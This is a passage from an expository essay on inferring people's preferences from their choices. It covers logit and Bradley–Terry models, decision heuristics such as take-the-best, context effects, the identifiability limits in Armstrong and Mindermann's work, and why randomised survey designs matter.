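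A better remedy is to use the autoencoder only to suggest features and then measure them directly. A language model or a person reads each pair of answers and records, for example, which is more informal. The analyst then fits the weights using these records. Each weight applies to the feature as described, and its accuracy depends on the reader instead of the autoencoder. An L1 penalty also becomes reasonable, because these are features someone might plausibly ignore when choosing.

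Movva and colleagues compared datasets by having a language model mark 10,000 pairs from each one for the same list of features. They did not use the penalty. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Because the feature had the same definition in every dataset, the difference can't be due to separate autoencoders learning different features.

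## What if the logit model misdescribes how people choose?

If the logit model is wrong, the estimated weights are those that make it best fit the person's answers to a particular survey. They may predict similar choices well, but a survey with different options can produce different weights, and a different support, for the same person.

### One reason per choice

*Take-the-best*, which appeared earlier as the basis for a prior, is a rule of thumb that the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein described in 1996. A person following it compares the options one feature at a time, in a fixed order, and decides on the first feature that differs. Suppose a tenant checks for a balcony first, then a lift, then good light. If only one of two flats has a balcony, the tenant takes it, even if the other has both a lift and good light. The tenant considers the lift only if both flats have a balcony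 or neither does.

When every feature is either present or absent, weights that double with each rank produce exactly these choices, such as 4 for the balcony, 2 for the lift and 1 for light. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* gives the general condition that each weight must be larger than the sum of the weights below it. Sparse reasoning therefore doesn't always give sparse weights. If a tenant ranks ten features this way, only one feature decides any given choice, but describing their choices takes ten non-zero weights.

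Now suppose the tenant follows the rule 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks the other flat. If each flat in a survey has each feature with probability one half, a logit model fitted to very many choices has weights of about 2.7, 1.4 and 0.7, close to the ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. But if the two flats in every pair differ in all three features, with each feature assigned to one of them at random, the rule always picks the flat with the balcony. The weights are then about 2.2, 0 and 0, so the tenant appears to care only about the balcony.

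The first set of weights also gets some choices badly wrong. When the tenant chooses between a flat with only a balcony and one with a lift and good light, it predicts that they take the flat with the balcony 63 percent of the time, but the true figure is 90 percent. With more features, an L1 penalty would probably remove the ones low in the order, because the sixth feature decides only about 16 choices in 1,000, too few to distinguish from noise.

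The rule fits measured features such as rent less well, because a difference of one euro would settle the choice. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, give each feature a threshold below which a difference doesn't count. Their model infers the order of the features, the preferred direction of each and the error rate. Three features allow 48 combinations of order and direction, and ten allow 3.7 billion, so for longer lists the program samples from the combinations. The basic model, without thresholds, predicted better than logistic regression on three of four data sets, though these concerned facts, such as professors' salaries, rather than preferences.

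### Counting reasons, and weighing them

*Tallying* is the opposite extreme and gives every feature the same weight. Someone who tallies would prefer the flat with the lift and good light to the one with the balcony.

It is hard to tell from ordinary pairs which rule a person uses. Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 data sets, where the task was to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. With all features reduced to yes or no, only 17 percent of the fitted rules had weights that met the condition for take-the-best. Yet the most important feature on which the two things differed gave the same answer as the full sum for 93 percent of pairs on average, and for 83 percent when the features kept their original values. To tell the rules apart, a survey needs pairs in which the most important feature favours one option and several lesser features favour the other.

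Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments to separate them and test them on people online. In its first run, 250 people chose between two products that several experts had marked as good or bad. The screen stated how reliable each expert was. In the theory that came out best, an expert's weight is

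reliability^a,

where a varies from person to person. With a = 0, all the weights are equal, as in tallying. With a = 1, each weight is the stated reliability. A large a gives take-the-best: for reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a = 5 is enough, because the weights become 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08.

On data from an older study, this theory's mean squared error in the share of people choosing an option was 0.038. The error was 0.054 when the weights were the stated reliabilities, and nearly 0.08 for both take-the-best and tallying. This is fairly encouraging for the logit model, because a weighted sum can represent all three strategies. It is less encouraging for a sparse prior, because none of them sets a weight to zero. Other evidence suggests that adding up features is more common than take-the-best. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* reports a study of fast choices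 in which 59 percent of people appeared to weigh all the features and 29 percent to use take-the-best.

In the second run, which used numerical ratings as features, a point seemed to matter more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. In a follow-up, 100 new people chose between pairs such as an option rated 1 and 4 and another rated 0 and 5, with the remaining ratings equal. They chose the option with the advantage at the low end 58 percent of the time, while a linear rule that treats the two steps alike predicts 50 percent. Moving both options up the scale also weakened people's preference between them, but by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance. An analyst can correct the features for this curvature by using, say, the square root of each rating, and the utility is still a weighted sum.

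### When a third option changes the choice between two

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, gives an example with sightseeing trips. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent London, and both trips include free coffee. Then a third trip appears, to London without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 percent. Hardly anyone wants the new trip, but it makes the similar, better one more attractive. The logit model can't produce this *context effect*, because in that model an added option lowers every other option's probability in the same proportion.

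The fitted weights have to absorb the effect. Suppose that the final shares are 58 percent for Paris, 40 for London with coffee and 2 for London without. A logit model with one weight for Paris and one for coffee can match these shares exactly:

- Paris gets a weight of log(58/40), or 0.37. The original choice between two trips gave log(70/30), or 0.85.
- Coffee gets log(40/2), or 3.0.

The model more than halves the preference for Paris and gives coffee eight times the weight of the city. It predicts that 93 percent of people would choose London with coffee over Paris without. Coffee isn't worth much, but its weight is large because anybody can see that the same trip with free coffee is better.

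De Peuter and colleagues (2024) start from a theory by Andrew Howes and others in which such reversals are compatible with stable preferences. The person doesn't know exactly how good each option is and has two noisy sources of information. One is a rough impression of each option's utility. The other is a set of feature-by-feature comparisons of which option has more, with small differences counting as ties. The person combines the two by Bayes' theorem and picks the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee clearly beats another option on one feature and loses to it on none, which is evidence in its favour that Paris lacks.

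Computing the choice probabilities exactly would require averaging over every possible impression and comparison. De Peuter and colleagues therefore train one neural network to predict the expected utilities and a second to predict the choices. They compared this model with the plain logit model and with Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson's *context logit*, whose weights shift with the average features of the available options. They also built a combined model, which adds these shifts to the theory. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood on held-out choices; lower is better.

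| Choices between | Plain logit | Context logit | Howes's theory | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The simpler context logit scored better than the psychological theory on the district and car data, although the difference on the cars could be due to chance. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the car data had too few sets of options to train the networks. The plain logit scored only 2 to 7 percent worse than the best model, even though the hotel and property studies were designed to provoke context effects.

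The weights differed much more. In the district study, people chose which of two voting districts looked more compact, and small groups separately ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues checked whether the weights inferred from the choices would reproduce those rankings, using a rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The plain logit scored 0.16, the context logit 0.29 and the psychological theory 0.62. So the context logit predicted the choices better than the psychological theory did, but reproduced the rankings much less well. Six sets are a small test, and the theory also benefited from informative priors on its noise settings. Still, an analyst who wants the weights shouldn't pick a model by its predictions alone.

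Utility in all these models is a weighted sum, so we can still put a Laplace prior on the weights. But the likelihood under the psychological theory isn't convex, so the estimate may depend on where the optimiser starts.

### What the fit converges to

More data can't make a false model true, but it does bring the estimate closer to something definite. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* works out what this is for the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person takes the first option of a pair with probability p, and the model predicts q. With unlimited data and no penalty, the fit minimises the average over pairs of

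p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two predictions. It is zero only when q equals p. The average counts each pair as often as it occurs in the data, so the answer depends on which comparisons somebody chose to collect. This is why the tenant who used take-the-best got three non-zero weights from one survey and one from the other.

The dependence can be extreme. Take three flats that cost €900, €940 and €980, each brighter than the cheaper ones. A tenant takes the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than €50, and otherwise takes the brighter one. The tenant therefore prefers the second flat to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Suppose again that the tenant follows the rule 90 percent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model gives every flat the same strength.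 If the survey leaves out the pair with the €80 gap, the model predicts that the tenant would take the €980 flat over the €900 one 99 percent of the time, although the tenant would actually do so only 10 percent of the time.

A simulation in the same paper used two sets of choice probabilities, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't, built so that both had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimated scores were close to these best-fitting scores in both cases. But the average error in the choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the model was false and 2.8 when it was true. So stable estimates from a large sample are not evidence that the model is right.

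According to the paper, the Bradley–Terry model also holds when the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently. Developers break this condition when they create a preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which the paper treats as a warning sign that the model may not fit.

### Values or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that, without further assumptions, we can't correct a wrong model of how people choose by learning the right one from the same choices we use to infer their preferences.

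We can split a person into a *reward function*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. We observe only the actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

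A common response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and point to several absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless.
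- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

The absurd explanations are short because any explanation already contains a way to compute the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code can label that behaviour as what the person wants. A realistic explanation also has to state how strong each bias is, for example how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones, and they call this a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single symbol.

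Even if we could rule out the absurd explanations, we could still explain the person's choices by reversing everything they want and having the planner aim for the worst outcome instead of the best. This predicts the same behaviour, and the program is hardly any longer.

The argument still applies with a sparsity prior. In a logit model with inverse noise β, the choice probabilities depend on β times θ, so weights of −θ with a β of −1 fit exactly as well as θ with a β of 1. Both sets of weights have the same support and the same L1 penalty, so the prior doesn't favor either. We reject the first because we assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, and setting β to 1 builds that assumption in. If the planner can take any form, the prior is harmful because it favors setting every weight to zero, which would mean that the person has no preferences and the planner alone accounts for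 their choices. The free noise level that cancelled the penalty in an earlier section was a small case of the same problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". Instead of assuming a fixed kind of noise or nothing at all, we can make modest assumptions about human psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for instance, allow for false beliefs and for plans that change as the moment of choice approaches. Suppose a tenant takes a flat with a free first month and a higher rent afterwards. The tenant may care little about the later rent, or may care but give too much weight to the present. If we assume a particular form for the bias towards the present, we can tell these explanations apart by offering the same deal on a lease that starts next year. A tenant with the bias will often turn it down, while one who doesn't mind the later rent will still accept.

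The district study suggests that such assumptions can help, since the model that included more psychology recovered the separate rankings best. But the choices alone can't confirm the assumptions, and a wrong one can make an analyst confidently wrong about what somebody wants.

### How people read one another's choices

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether those assumptions resemble an inverted logit model. The model starts with a prior on how much a stranger likes each item and updates it by Bayes' theorem after the stranger makes a choice.

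In the first experiment, 43 students received 47 cards, each showing some bags of sweets and which bag a person had taken. That bag always contained sweet X. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. Taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets is strong evidence, while taking a bag of four sweets that includes X over a single sweet is weak evidence, because most people would take four sweets over one anyway. The model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order. Another 42 students judged how well the person tolerated shock X, with electric shocks in place of sweets, and the correlation was 0.90.

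The main alternative was a regression on ten facts about each card, such as how many items the person had turned down. With a lasso penalty, its average correlation with the students' answers on held-out cards was 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks. The inverted model's correlations were higher, though only slightly for shocks, and it was not fitted to the students' answers. Averages also hide differences between students. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report on the same task by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, sorted 39 of the students who judged shocks into groups with similar answers. Some version of the inverted model fitted two groups (20 students), while simple rules about the cards fitted two others (nine students) better. The remaining ten students did not fit into any group.

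Two further experiments asked people which of two strangers liked X more. In the second experiment, with 160 people, the average answer agreed with the model in all eight comparisons. One of these had puzzled earlier researchers, because one stranger had taken fewer items and the other had turned more down, and each fact counts as evidence of liking X. The third experiment, with 30 people, tested whether observers expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, they would learn no more from seeing a stranger make the same choice several times than from seeing it once. People treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as they should if choices are noisy.

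The experiments support the general idea of inverting a noisy choice, but not the logit formula, because a probit model, which has normal instead of Gumbel noise, did practically as well. They don't support a sparse prior either, since the model's prior assumed that people like nearly every sweet. The strangers were hypothetical, so the students couldn't be right or wrong about them, and people who make the same assumptions will agree with each other even where those assumptions are false.

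### Predicting a choice and causing it

Jern and colleagues open with an example of a different problem. Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich, and that box is also the only one with a cookie. The sandwich predicts her choice perfectly, but she may have wanted the cookie. If nobody recorded which boxes had cookies, a choice model would attribute her choice to the sandwich.

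The same can happen with flats even if the logit model is exactly right. Suppose that tenants care about quiet, with a weight of 1, and not at all about the floor. Each pair has one flat on a high floor and one on a low floor, and 80 percent of the high flats are quiet, compared with 20 percent of the low ones. Tenants then choose the higher flat 64 percent of the time. If the data don't record noise, they appear to choose it for its height, and the fitted model gives the floor a weight of 0.57. This weight helps predict which of the existing flats will let first, but it would mislead a developer who adds floors to a block beside a motorway, where the upper flats are as loud as the lower ones. An L1 penalty can't help, because the feature that matters isn't among the candidates, and data from more leases would only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise.

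Randomising the options solves this. If a survey assigns each flat's floor at random, independently of its other features, high and low flats are equally quiet on average, so any tendency to choose the high ones must come from the floor. In the example, tenants would choose the higher flat half the time, and the weight on floor would be zero.

People can partly undo this by inferring attributes that the description leaves out. If it doesn't mention noise, someone who reads "seventh floor" may picture a quiet flat, and the estimated weight on floor then includes the value of quiet again. Stating the noise level and randomising it too separates the two. But randomising each attribute independently also produces offers such as a cheap, bright penthouse in the centre, and people may suspect a catch the survey doesn't mention.

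Randomisation also lets the analyst compare simple shares instead of fitted weights, which helps when the logit model is in doubt. In the first survey of the tenant who uses take-the-best, the tenant chooses a flat with a balcony over one without 90 percent of the time. The shares are 70 percent for the lift and 60 percent for light. These shares measure the average effect of each feature in that survey, whatever rule the tenant follows. In the second survey, where the balcony always differs, the shares are 90, 50 and 50 percent. Both sets are correct for their own surveys, so anyone who wants to know how a feature will affect real choices should randomise it among options like those people will face.
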